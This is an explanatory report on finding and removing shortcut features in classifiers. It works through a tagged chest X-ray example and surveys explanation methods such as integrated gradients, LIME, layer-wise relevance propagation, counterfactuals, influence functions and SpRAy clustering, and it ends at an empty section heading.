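# Explainable AI for debiasing: finding and removing shortcut features in classifiers

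## What is a shortcut feature, and why does ordinary testing miss it?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as X-rays into sick and healthy. Developers start with a neural network, which is a large formula with many adjustable numbers (its weights), and give it examples labeled with the right answers. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the network's answers match the labels. The developers then measure its accuracy on examples not used in training. Neither the training nor the test determines which properties of the input the network uses. It may separate the X-rays by the state of the lungs, or by a tag that one hospital's staff put in the corner of the film.

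Explainable AI is the branch of research that tries to make this dependence visible. Debiasing here means finding a property that a classifier should not depend on and removing the dependence. The property may concern people, as when a hiring model relies on gender, but it can also be a watermark, a ruler or the background colour.

The best-known name for this problem, the *Clever Hans effect*, comes from a horse that the schoolteacher Wilhelm von Osten showed around Germany in the early 1900s. Hans answered sums by tapping a hoof, and a commission that investigated in 1904 found no trick. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied what the horse could see. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he couldn't. He was reacting to small changes in posture and expression that people made unknowingly when the taps reached the right number. In machine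 learning, the term refers to a model scoring well because it relies on a similar cue that happens to accompany the right answer.

### Correlation in the data, reliance in the model

A *spurious correlation* is a pattern in the data in which a feature and a label occur together for reasons unrelated to the task. A *shortcut feature* depends on the model as well as the data. It is an input feature that the model uses and that predicts the label in the training data, but that has no valid connection to the task. The *intended feature* is the one the developers want the model to use instead.

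*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, makes the same distinction as this report between a spurious correlation, which is in the dataset, and a shortcut, which exists only when a model bases its decisions on that correlation. People often confuse the two. With the same data, one model can use the correlation while another does not. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two models with excellent scores on the same photographs and found that only one recognised horses by a copyright tag.

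According to the survey, spurious correlations have two origins. Some exist in the world, as when a photograph's background predicts the kind of bird because water birds spend more time on water. Others come from data collection, as when every picture of a water bird carries the same photographer's signature. More careful collection can remove the signature, but the correlation between water birds and water would remain unless someone staged the photographs.

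There is no agreed formal definition of a shortcut feature, as *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) points out. It proposes one that requires both a non-causal correlation and a model's erroneous reliance on it. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) uses probabilities to define a feature as spurious if it carries information about the label that the core feature lacks during training, but carries no such information once the model is in use. This definition leaves out some features that a model may rely on. For example, if the lungs in a chest image alone determine the diagnosis, a tag on the image adds no information even in training, but a network may still use it.

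### The tagged X-rays

Suppose two hospitals supply 1,000 chest X-rays, 500 from sick patients and 500 from healthy ones. One hospital mainly treats people who have the disease, and its technicians put a tag on the film. The other mostly does screening and uses no tag. The tag appears on 490 of the X-rays from sick patients (98%) and 10 of those from healthy patients (2%). These numbers match a deliberately harsh set-up that *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) used to compare repair methods.

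Suppose one model uses only the tag and predicts "sick" whenever it is present. A second model bases its prediction on the lungs alone and is right 95% of the time, whatever appears in the corner of the film.

| | Images | Tag-only model | Lung model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, with tag | 490 | 100% | 95% |
| Sick, no tag | 10 | 0% | 95% |
| Healthy, with tag | 10 | 0% | 95% |
| Healthy, no tag | 490 | 100% | 95% |
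| Ordinary accuracy | 1,000 | 98% | 95% |
| Average group accuracy | | 50% | 95% |
| Worst-group accuracy | | 0% | 95% |

Each of the first four rows covers one *group*, which is all the examples of one class that either contain the shortcut feature or lack it. *Average group accuracy* is the unweighted mean of the four groups' accuracies, which equals ordinary accuracy on a test set where the groups are the same size. *Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest of the four.

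The tag-only model scores 50%, the same as random guessing, but its errors depend on the tag. It gets every sick patient with a tag right and every sick patient without one wrong. An average doesn't show this difference, so researchers tend to also report results for the group on which the model performs worst.

Ordinary testing misses this because the test set normally comes from the same data as the training set. Developers shuffle their images and hold some back, so the held-back images contain the tag in the same proportions. Delzer and Bender split their 1,000 images into 800 for training and 200 for validation, the set on which developers choose between candidate models. Each of the two small groups then has two validation images. The tag-only model would get 196 of the 200 right and the lung model about 190, so a developer choosing by overall accuracy would wrongly pick the tag-only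 model. Computing accuracy separately for each group hardly helps, since a group with two images can only score 0, 50 or 100%, and one chance error can cut its score from 100% to 50%.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example of a shortcut that ordinary testing misses. The researchers trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with this layout but did no better than chance when the shapes were moved. At least three rules fit the training images: classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing on similar images can't show which rule the network uses, however many images there are, so the test must include images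 that break the pattern.

*UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, tests a suspected cue directly. It measures how often the model gives the cue's usual label on training examples where the cue is present but the true label contradicts it, then compares this with the rate where the cue is absent. In the X-ray case, this means comparing how often the model labels healthy patients as sick with and without a tag. The rates are 100% and 0% for the tag-only model, but both are 5% for the lung model, even though the tag is just as strongly correlated with disease in its training data.

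But the groups in the table exist only because somebody knew about the tag and recorded which images carry it. Without those records, nobody can compute group accuracy. Explanation methods are meant to reveal shortcuts that nobody has noticed.

### Why training tends to end at the tag

A network trained on these X-rays could in principle use the lungs, but standard training tends to produce simple rules even when complex ones would also fit. This tendency, called *simplicity bias*, favors a bright mark in a fixed corner because the mark is much simpler to detect than disease.

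Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) gave the classic demonstration in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They joined pairs of small images, a handwritten 0 with a car for one class and a handwritten 1 with a truck for the other, so that either half was enough to identify the class. Then they shuffled one half at a time among the test images. Accuracy fell to chance when they shuffled the digits but stayed essentially the same when they shuffled the vehicles, so the networks were using only the digits. In separate experiments on synthetic data, networks relied on the simplest feature even when every complex feature predicted the label better.

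Later work shows that networks do not always ignore complex features, though the bias toward simple ones seems real outside toy data. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returned to the digits and vehicles and obtained networks that do use the vehicle half, with an approach that treats a network's top-ranked components as its most important features. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports networks that learn from a few coarse, low-frequency cues in images even though the many fine-grained cues are more predictive.

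How much data would it take to get past the tag? Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. A rule costs a fixed number of bits $L$ to write down, plus on average $D$ extra bits per example to correct its imperfect predictions. With $N$ examples the total is

$$L + N \cdot D.$$

A tag rule has a small $L$ and a larger $D$. A lung rule has a large $L$ and, if it is good, a small $D$. The lung rule becomes the cheaper one when

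$$N > \frac{L_{\text{lung}} - L_{\text{tag}}}{D_{\text{tag}} - D_{\text{lung}}}.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the lung rule is perfect but takes 1,000 more bits to write down than the tag rule. A tag that is wrong 2% of the time adds about 0.14 bits per image, so the lung rule gives the shorter total description above roughly 7,000 images. If the tag were wrong 10% of the time, that threshold would fall to about 2,100. If it were never wrong, no amount of data would favor the lung rule. This fits an experiment in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), where a shortcut in bird photographs became easier to learn as its correlation with the label grew stronger.

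Marty and colleagues tested the theory on coloured digits and found that networks moved from one feature to another in the order it predicts. But adding data does not always prevent shortcuts. With still more data, it can become worthwhile for a network to learn complicated cues that identify where each image came from, and these may fail at a new hospital just as the tag does.

The compression argument predicts which rule a classifier will learn, but not how training leads to it. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved what happens step by step in a small network. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training procedure, takes a batch of examples, measures the error, and moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces it. Each example in their model is a list of $d$ numbers, all +1 or −1. The true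 label depends on whether the first two numbers differ (the "exclusive or", or XOR, rule), and neither number is useful without the other. The third number is the shortcut, which agrees with the label in all but a small fraction $\lambda$ of examples. For the X-rays, $\lambda$ would be 0.02.

Early in training, the network's response to the shortcut grows exponentially. Its response to the intended signal also grows exponentially, but starts smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$. The shortcut then slows the signal's growth, because an example changes the weights only to the extent that the network misclassifies it or classifies it with low confidence. Once the network can use the shortcut to classify the great majority of examples with high confidence, those examples contribute almost nothing further, and the signal's growth becomes exponentially small. As $d$ increases, accuracy tends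 to 100% on examples where the shortcut agrees with the label and to 0% where it doesn't. This happens even with about as much data as would be enough to learn the XOR rule without the shortcut.

The theorem covers a two-layer network and an extreme correlation, with $\lambda$ shrinking towards zero as $d$ grows. When LaBonte and Muthukumar kept $\lambda$ fixed and large enough in simulations, the network later learned the intended rule in some neurons but kept the shortcut in others. The proof does not show where a real X-ray network with 2% exceptions would fall between these outcomes.

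### Transparency, and what to do with it

"Transparency" can mean that the model consists of parts a person can read. A linear model has one weight per feature, the same for every input, and a shallow decision tree is a short list of questions. If "tag present" were an input to a linear model, anyone could see a large weight on it, but the model would still be using the tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues noted in 2019 that many scientific fields had preferred linear models for their readability, even when this meant less predictive power.

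The word can also mean an explanation added to a finished model that nobody can read directly. Most work on image classifiers is of this kind. An *explanation method* is used to identify which inputs, concepts or training examples a decision depended on. It might score each pixel's contribution, or change an image just enough to flip the model's answer. The difference matters for debiasing because an added explanation is a separate calculation about the model and can be wrong, whereas the weights of a linear model are the model itself.

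Explanation-based debiasing usually follows four steps, which Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) call Reveal2Revise in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*. The first is to *reveal* the dependence, for example by noticing that the explanations of many "sick" predictions highlight the corner of the film. The second is to *describe* it in a form a computer can use, which may be a list of the images with tags, a mask over the corner, or a direction in the network's internal activations that tracks the tag. The third is to *remove* the dependence by changing the data, the training or the network itself. The fourth is to *check* the result, ideally with the group accuracies above, and repeat the steps if the tag still affects the predictions.

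Before describing a feature that has been revealed, someone must judge whether it is spurious, and no explanation method can make that judgement. Pahde and colleagues want developers and domain experts to make it together, and their medical examples show why. A scanner's watermark has nothing to do with disease, but a dermatologist's pen mark on the skin has a medical meaning, even though it has no causal effect on the diagnosis. Whether a feature is spurious also depends on the task. If the aim were to classify habitats, the water behind the bird would be the intended feature and the bird would be the distraction.

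Statistics textbooks define a spurious correlation as a non-causal one, but machine learning researchers mostly use the term differently. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) reviewed 287 papers and found a causal definition in 12 of them. Far more papers objected that a correlation would not generalise to new data (126), was irrelevant to the task (104), was harmful (80) or was one a human would not use (53). Some papers gave several of these reasons.

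These reasons don't always apply together, even for the tag. If the classifier will only ever serve the same two hospitals, the tag is real evidence about which patients are likely to be sick, and it will keep working until one of the hospitals changes its patients or its tags. Someone who cares only about generalising to next month's X-rays might let the classifier use the tag, but a radiologist who wants a second opinion on the lungs would not.

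## How can the explanation of a single decision point to a shortcut?

Take a much simplified X-ray classifier that looks at only two things: the hospital's tag and a lesion, a patch of diseased tissue in the lung. Each counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent, and the classifier computes a score for "sick":

$$f = 3 \times \text{tag} + 1 \times \text{lesion}.$$

The classifier predicts "sick" when its score is above 2. An X-ray with both features scores 4, and 3 of those points come from the tag.

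A real network has millions of weights, and its inputs are pixels rather than named features such as "tag". Several explanation methods are meant to recover something like the split into 3 and 1 for such a network. They produce an *attribution*, which scores how much each input feature contributed to one decision. An attribution drawn over an image is called a *heatmap*.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

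The earliest of these methods measure how much the score would change if one pixel changed slightly. This rate of change is the gradient, which software computes with the same procedure it uses to train the network. The user supplies an image and picks the class whose score they want to explain. If the model relies on the tag, the heatmap should highlight the corner where the tag appears.

In the two-feature model, the gradient is 3 for the tag and 1 for the lesion. The tag's gradient is still 3 for an X-ray with no tag, even though the tag contributed nothing to that score. Lapuschkin and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that a gradient describes how the output varies near an image, not what produced the output. Multiplying each gradient by the feature's value fixes this case, giving 3 for the tag and 1 for the lesion when the tag is present, and 0 and 1 when it is absent.

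Gradients can't reveal a shortcut when the classifier's score levels off. Suppose the classifier adds up its features but caps the score at 3. With both features present, the sum is 4, so a slight change to either one leaves the score at 3. Both gradients are therefore zero, and the heatmap is blank even though the model relies heavily on the tag. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) demonstrated this failure with a one-input network and argued that it makes gradients highlight irrelevant pixels in practice.

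Their remedy, *integrated gradients*, starts from a *baseline*, an uninformative input such as an all-black image. It blends the baseline into the real image in small steps and averages the gradients along the way. For pixel $i$ of image $x$, with baseline $x'$, the attribution is

$$(x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

In the capped model, let the baseline be an X-ray with neither feature. The score climbs until the blend is three quarters complete, then stays at 3. The tag therefore gets 3 × 0.75 = 2.25 and the lesion gets 0.75. These add up to 3, the difference between the image's score and the baseline's. This property, called *completeness*, always holds for the exact integral. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually approximate the integral to within 5%, and they advise developers to check the sum and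 add steps if it is too far from the score difference.

The user must also choose a baseline, and this choice affects the attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one that the model scores near zero and that carries no signal of its own. But even with a black image as the baseline, any black pixel in the input gets an attribution of zero, however the model uses it, because the formula includes the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$. The attributions can therefore reveal a white tag but not a black pen mark.

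Methods that satisfy completeness can also divide the credit differently. If a model outputs the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input that equals 1. Another method that satisfies completeness, based on averaging over the orders in which the inputs could appear, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues conceded that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective. They argued that their method was unique within a broad family, but later work found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, as Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*. Their paper offers four new sets of axioms that each single out integrated gradients. The exact size of an attribution, such as "75% of the score came from the tag", therefore depends partly on which axioms one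 accepts.

The method can still reveal things nobody was looking for. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that sorts questions by the kind of answer they need. In one question about the basketball player Charles Oakley, the word "charles" counted as evidence that the question needed a yes-or-no answer.

### LIME

Computing gradients requires access to the network's internals. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which requires only the ability to run the model. LIME estimates which parts of an input, when present or absent, best account for the model's behaviour on similar inputs.

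For an image, LIME first divides the picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, called superpixels. It makes many copies with random patches greyed out and records the model's score for each one. Then it fits a simple linear model $g$, with one weight per patch, by minimising

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2 .$$

Here $f(z)$ is the classifier's score for copy $z$, and $\pi_x(z)$ gives more weight to copies closer to the original image $x$. A limit on the number of patches keeps the explanation short. In the two-feature model, which has no such limit, the four possible copies score 4, 3, 1 and 0. Weights of 3 for the tag and 1 for the lesion fit these scores exactly.

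In an image, a shortcut appears as a patch that has a large weight but is irrelevant to the class. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and the explanation for a misclassified husky highlighted the snow. In text, the evidence is a list of words. Another of their classifiers distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out examples. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", a word from the message header that appeared in 22% of the training examples, almost always in posts about atheism.

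LIME only approximates the model, so its explanations may be inaccurate. Ribeiro and colleagues tested it on simple text classifiers whose important words they already knew, and it recovered more than 90% of them. LIME has more difficulty with deep networks. Sundararajan and colleagues objected that it can miss a feature, just as a gradient does, if all the altered copies of the input fall in a region where the score is flat.

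The choice of patches limits what an explanation can show. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tint is in every patch, so no set of present and absent patches can explain the decision.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) divides the classifier's score for an image among the image's pixels. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) proposed the method in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. It starts at the output and passes the score backwards through the network, one layer at a time, until it reaches the input. LRP requires no baseline image, but the user must choose among several versions of the propagation rule.

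A network consists of layers of small units, called neurons. Neuron $i$ sends neuron $j$ in the next layer the amount $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$, its own activation times the weight of the connection. If neuron $j$ has relevance $R_j$, the basic rule divides this among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each one sent:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{k} z_{kj}}\, R_j .$$

Nothing gets lost on the way, so the relevances in every layer add up to the output. This is the *conservation property*:

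$$\sum_i R_i = f(x).$$

In the two-feature model without the cap, the tag contributes 3 to the output of 4 and the lesion contributes 1. The tag's relevance is (3/4) × 4 = 3 and the lesion's is (1/4) × 4 = 1.

An extra layer shows why the rule is useful. Suppose neuron A computes 2 × tag, neuron B computes tag + lesion, and the output is A + B. This is the same function as before, but no weight in the network equals 3. When both features are present, A and B each equal 2, so each gets a relevance of 2. A passes all of its relevance to the tag. B received equal amounts from the tag and the lesion, so it passes 1 to each. The tag again gets a total of 3 and the lesion gets 1.

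Real networks also have constant terms, called biases, and most implementations add a small number to the denominator to keep it from being zero. Both absorb some relevance, and *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) notes that relevance is conserved except for these amounts.

Bach and colleagues showed with a counterexample that an explanation can satisfy conservation and still not make sense. The same can happen with the X-rays. Suppose clear lung tissue counts against "sick" with a weight of −1, so a tagged X-ray of a healthy patient scores 3 − 1 = 2. LRP assigns 3 to the tag and −1 to the clear lung. A rule that divided the score in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution would assign them 1.5 and 0.5, which also add up to 2, but the clear lung would then appear as evidence of disease.

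A more serious objection is that LRP attributions depend on how a network is wired as well as on the function it computes. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two networks that give identical outputs for every input but receive different LRP attributions. Two training runs could in principle produce such a pair by chance, and it is hard to see why one network should count as relying on the tag more than the other. Integrated gradients avoids this problem because it uses only the gradients of the function as a whole.

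### Checking a heatmap by deleting the tag

Anyone can test these attributions by editing the image. Deleting the tag from the X-ray that has both features lowers the uncapped score from 4 to 1. The drop of 3 matches the tag's relevance, and the decision changes to "healthy".

Lapuschkin and colleagues tested two models on horse photographs. For one model, the LRP heatmap was brightest in the lower left corner, over a copyright tag. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened that model's "horse" decision but barely changed the other model's. They then pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, and the first model's answer changed from "car" to "horse". The second edit is much better evidence of a shortcut than the heatmap.

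Deletion has its own problems. With the score capped at 3, the methods no longer agree on an X-ray that contains both features:

| Method | Tag | Lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| LRP, treating the capped output as one neuron | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| LIME, weighting all four copies equally and allowing a constant term | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Drop in score when the feature is deleted | 2 | 0 |

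Deleting the lesion changes nothing, because the tag alone is enough to reach the cap. If the lesion's weight were also 3, deleting the tag would change nothing either, and a developer might clear a model that calls every tagged patient sick. Pasting the tag onto a healthy patient's X-ray would expose the problem, so it helps to test both adding and removing the tag. Sundararajan and colleagues also warn that a score may drop simply because the edited picture looks unlike anything in the training data. A grey hole in the corner of an X-ray could have this effect.

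The check also depends on the user choosing the right image and class. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) advise confirming a visible shortcut by computing attributions for images that contain it and for the class it accompanies. In the two-feature model, for example, LRP gives the tag a relevance of 0 on an X-ray without one, even if the tag's absence is the whole reason the model predicts "healthy". A missing tag has no pixels to highlight. The copyright tag appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures, so someone browsing heatmaps would soon see it, but they could easily miss a rarer mark.

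### Counterfactuals

A *counterfactual* is a minimally changed version of an input that flips the model's decision. For a tagged X-ray with a lesion, removing the lesion leaves the uncapped score at 3, which is still "sick", while removing the tag lowers it to 1, which flips the decision. The counterfactual is therefore the same X-ray without the tag. A user who sees that the tag is gone but the lesion remains has strong evidence of a shortcut.

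Making the edit is difficult. If a program adjusts pixels just to change the score, it often flips the decision with a pattern too faint for people to see. A generative model, which has learned to produce realistic images, limits the edit to changes that could appear in a real picture.

In 2023, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues applied this approach to five skin cancer classifiers in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*. For each classifier, they trained a generator, a network that takes a photograph and a target score and returns an altered photograph. They trained it towards three goals at once. The altered photograph had to look real to a second network, the discriminator, which was trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. The classifier had to give the altered photograph roughly the target score. And when the generator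 received its own output with the original score as the target, it had to return something close to the original photograph, which discouraged needless changes.

Which real images the discriminator uses for comparison during training matters a great deal for finding shortcuts. In an earlier version of the method, it compared each generated image with real images that had received the same prediction. The generator could then fool the discriminator by copying anything typical of those images, including features that the classifier ignored. DeGrave and colleagues compared the generated images with all real images instead, so this copying no longer helped the generator.

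Researchers produced two versions of each photograph, known as counterfactuals, one that the classifier labelled benign and one that it labelled malignant. They asked two dermatologists to write down the differences without knowing which was which. The dermatologists listed darker lesions, which are a legitimate sign of melanoma, but also hair and the pinkness of the surrounding skin. For one classifier, they noted a difference in pinkness in 42% of the pairs. To check this, the researchers shifted the colours of 20,260 photographs with a formula instead of a generative model. Pinker images got more benign predictions from one classifier and more malignant ones from another, which was consistent with the counterfactuals. The largest shift in a classifier's output was 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1.

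A heatmap would probably have missed the pink tint, because it can only mark places and the tint covers the whole image. Even when a heatmap correctly marks a lesion, the viewer can't tell whether the model responded to its colour, its size or its ragged edge. *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) makes the same criticism, that heatmaps don't show which colour, pattern or texture affected the decision. A counterfactual shows the property itself changing, such as the lesion getting paler or smaller.

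Unlike heatmaps, counterfactuals can also reveal a shortcut that the starting image doesn't contain. A generator that turns an untagged, healthy X-ray into a "sick" one could add a tag, but only if it has learned to draw tags. DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis provides little information about features that rarely appear in the images. A generator may also change several things at once. DeGrave and colleagues could not tell whether the darker surrounding skin in their counterfactuals meant a darker skin tone or dimmer lighting.

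Their generators each took between a week and a month to train. Many newer methods avoid this long training by using diffusion models, which produce images by removing noise in small steps. A typical method adds some noise to the original photograph and then removes it, using the classifier's gradient to steer each step towards the other class. Luu, Le and colleagues (2025), in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, use a heatmap-style method to find the region that matters, then edit that region. *MaskDiME* (2026) needs no additional training and uses the classifier's gradients to set masks that confine the edit. Confined edits are easier to interpret, but they seem poorly suited to a shortcut like the pink tint, which covers the whole picture.

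### Influence functions

None of the methods so far shows where the model learned to use the tag. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapts influence functions from statistics to estimate how a prediction would change if one training example had been missing. Removing the example and retraining would measure this directly, but doing so for every example usually takes far too much computation, so the method makes its estimates from the finished model.

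Let $L(z)$ be the model's loss on example $z$, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The influence of training example $z$ on a test example is

$$\mathcal{I}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z).$$

The gradient on the right gives the direction in which $z$ shifts the model's weights. The matrix $H$ measures how strongly the training data as a whole constrain the weights in each direction. The gradient on the left measures how much a change in the weights affects the loss on the test example. With $n$ training examples, removing $z$ changes this loss by about $-\mathcal{I}/n$. The training example helped the prediction if removing it would raise the loss, and hurt the prediction if removing it would lower the loss.

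If the helpful training images listed for a tagged X-ray all carry the tag, whatever the lungs look like, that would be evidence of a shortcut. The user needs the training data, which the buyer of a finished product may not have. Adebayo and colleagues add that the test image must contain the suspected shortcut, as it must for a heatmap.

Koh and Liang trained a linear model on the hospital records of about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would be readmitted. The data included 24 children under ten, 3 of whom had been readmitted. The researchers removed 20 of the children who had not been readmitted, so that 3 of the remaining 4 had been, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set. The cause wasn't clear from the model's weights, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger weight than the one that marked a patient as a child. The researchers then estimated how removing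 each training patient would affect the prediction for a misclassified child chosen at random. The four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. Estimating the effect of altering a training example, instead of removing it, also pointed to the "child" feature.

That case suits the method unusually well because four examples caused the whole problem. When 490 X-rays carry the tag, removing any one of them barely changes the model, and the user has to recognise the pattern in the ranking. Koh and Liang did not settle how to handle the effect of a whole group of patients. The mathematics also assumes a simpler kind of model than a deep network. Their estimates still correlated at 0.86 with the results of actual retraining in an image network that broke the method's assumptions, but it had only 2,616 weights.

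A ranking of whole images doesn't show which part of each image mattered, so a user could look at ten tagged X-rays and notice only that they came from older patients. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, combine influence with heatmaps. They score how similarly a training image and a test image would change the model's weights, then compute the gradient of that score with respect to each pixel of the training image. When a training photograph contained both a person and a dog, the heatmap highlighted the person for a test image of a person and the dog for a test image of a dog. They report that the method also exposed shortcuts that conventional attribution had missed, which were based on small patches in the training images.

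## How can a whole model be searched for shortcuts nobody has named?

Heatmaps and counterfactuals explain one decision at a time, so anyone using them to find shortcuts has to choose which images to look at. If a tell-tale mark appears on only one X-ray in 200, a developer who looks at 100 random heatmaps has about a 61% chance of missing it.

In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes of their photograph collection and still missed a shortcut in one of their networks. The network partly recognised aeroplanes by the padding that software had added at the edges of the pictures to make them square. The researchers found the shortcut only after a program had sorted the heatmaps into groups.

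### Clustering the heatmaps

The program *Spectral Relevance Analysis* (SpRAy) is based on the assumptions that a model has a limited number of ways to reach an answer, and that images the model treats the same way have similar heatmaps.

SpRAy starts by computing a heatmap for every image in a class, usually with layer-wise relevance propagation. It often shrinks the heatmaps, which saves time and makes small differences in position matter less. It then gives each pair of heatmaps $h_i$ and $h_j$ a similarity score, for example

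$$s_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Identical heatmaps score 1, and the score falls towards 0 the more two heatmaps differ. The user sets $\sigma$, which controls how fast the score falls. SpRAy keeps the scores between near neighbours and sets the rest to 0. This gives a graph in which each heatmap is a point and similar heatmaps have strong links.

The word "spectral" refers to the next step, which computes the eigenvectors of the matrix

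$$L = I - D^{-1}S.$$

$S$ contains the similarity scores, and $D$ is a diagonal matrix with each heatmap's total similarity to the others. Each eigenvector of $L$ has one number per heatmap, and in the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, strongly linked heatmaps have similar numbers. Suppose the heatmaps for the "sick" X-rays form two groups, one bright at the tag and one bright at the lungs, with no links between the groups. Then $L$ has two eigenvalues of exactly zero, and their eigenvectors are constant within each group. If SpRAy uses each heatmap's two numbers from these eigenvectors as coordinates, all the tag heatmaps land on one spot and all the lung heatmaps on another.

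Real groups have a few links between them, so the eigenvalues are only close to zero. The number of small eigenvalues before a large jump suggests how many groups there are. A clustering algorithm can then separate the groups, or a person can look for them on a two-dimensional plot. Either way, someone has to inspect each cluster and decide whether it shows a legitimate strategy or a shortcut.

SpRAy produced four clusters for the model that recognised horses by a copyright tag. One showed horses with riders, and another hurdles and other riding equipment. The remaining two showed the tag, one in portrait pictures and the other in landscape pictures. A single shortcut can therefore produce several clusters if it appears in different places. In the aeroplane pictures, the heatmaps in the suspicious cluster were bright along the padded borders, which mostly showed plain blue background. When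 Lapuschkin and colleagues changed how they padded the pictures, the network's output changed strongly, which is good evidence that it was using the padding.

### How reliable are the clusters?

The copyright tag was a fairly easy target because it was either present or absent, and fairly common. Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy on harder cases in 2026. They trained networks on data with known shortcuts, then checked how well SpRAy identified the images that contained them.

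| Task | Shortcut feature | True group sizes | Correct labels in each group SpRAy formed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a small square | Background brightness | 490 / 10 / 10 / 490 | 100% / 100% / 82% / 99.8% |
| Brightness of a small square | Background brightness | 250 / 250 / 490 / 10 | 99% / 98% / 99.8% / 100% |
| Smiling or not | Opacity of a watermark | 490 / 10 / 10 / 490 | 99% / 20% / 58% / 99% |
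| Smiling or not | Opacity of a watermark | 250 / 250 / 490 / 10 | none usable |
| Blond or not | Gender | both versions | none usable |
| Cancer in tissue samples | Hospital's colour cast | 490 / 10 / 10 / 490 | one class only: 73% / 99.6% |
| Cancer in tissue samples | Hospital's colour cast | 250 / 250 / 490 / 10 | 71% / 65% / 99.8% / 82% |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles | Follicle size | 401 / 125 / 114 / 660 | 87% / 76% / 63% / 97% |

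The labels were nearly perfect for background brightness and got much worse as the shortcut became more complex. SpRAy produced no usable labels for gender in face photographs, which depends on many smaller cues, such as beards, make-up and the shape of the chin. The watermark was harder to label than the copyright tag because every picture had a watermark and only its opacity varied.

The 20% figure is less of a problem if the aim is only to discover a shortcut. SpRAy put 30 unsmiling faces in the group for bold watermarks, and 6 of them had one. Only 10 of all 500 unsmiling faces had a bold watermark, so someone browsing this group would see bold watermarks ten times as often as someone browsing at random. But many repair methods need a label for each image, and this group is a poor source of labels because four out of five would be wrong.

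These results also required a lot of manual work. Delzer and Bender tried four automatic clustering algorithms. Three almost never gave usable labels, and the fourth, DBSCAN, did so only occasionally. They think the algorithms may have struggled with extreme differences in group size. Because the algorithms were so unreliable, they drew the cluster boundaries by hand on two-dimensional plots, after trying many settings. The setting that mattered most was the choice of network layer. A middle layer worked best for background brightness, while layers near the output usually worked best for the other shortcuts. Clear heatmaps did not guarantee good clusters, since readable ones for faces clustered badly and ugly ones for the squares clustered well.

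Delzer and Bender knew what they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who didn't could have got the same results. The table therefore probably overstates how well SpRAy would do in a search for unknown shortcuts.

Some of SpRAy's failures look more like successes if the goal is to find unknown shortcuts. In the tissue images, it grouped together a few pictures with a black bar across them, which all happened to be in the healthy class. In the hair-colour data, it often grouped the photographs by background colour instead of gender. Delzer and Bender treat these groupings as distractions from the shortcuts they were studying, and nobody tested whether the networks relied on the bar or the background.

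### Shortcuts that vary from image to image

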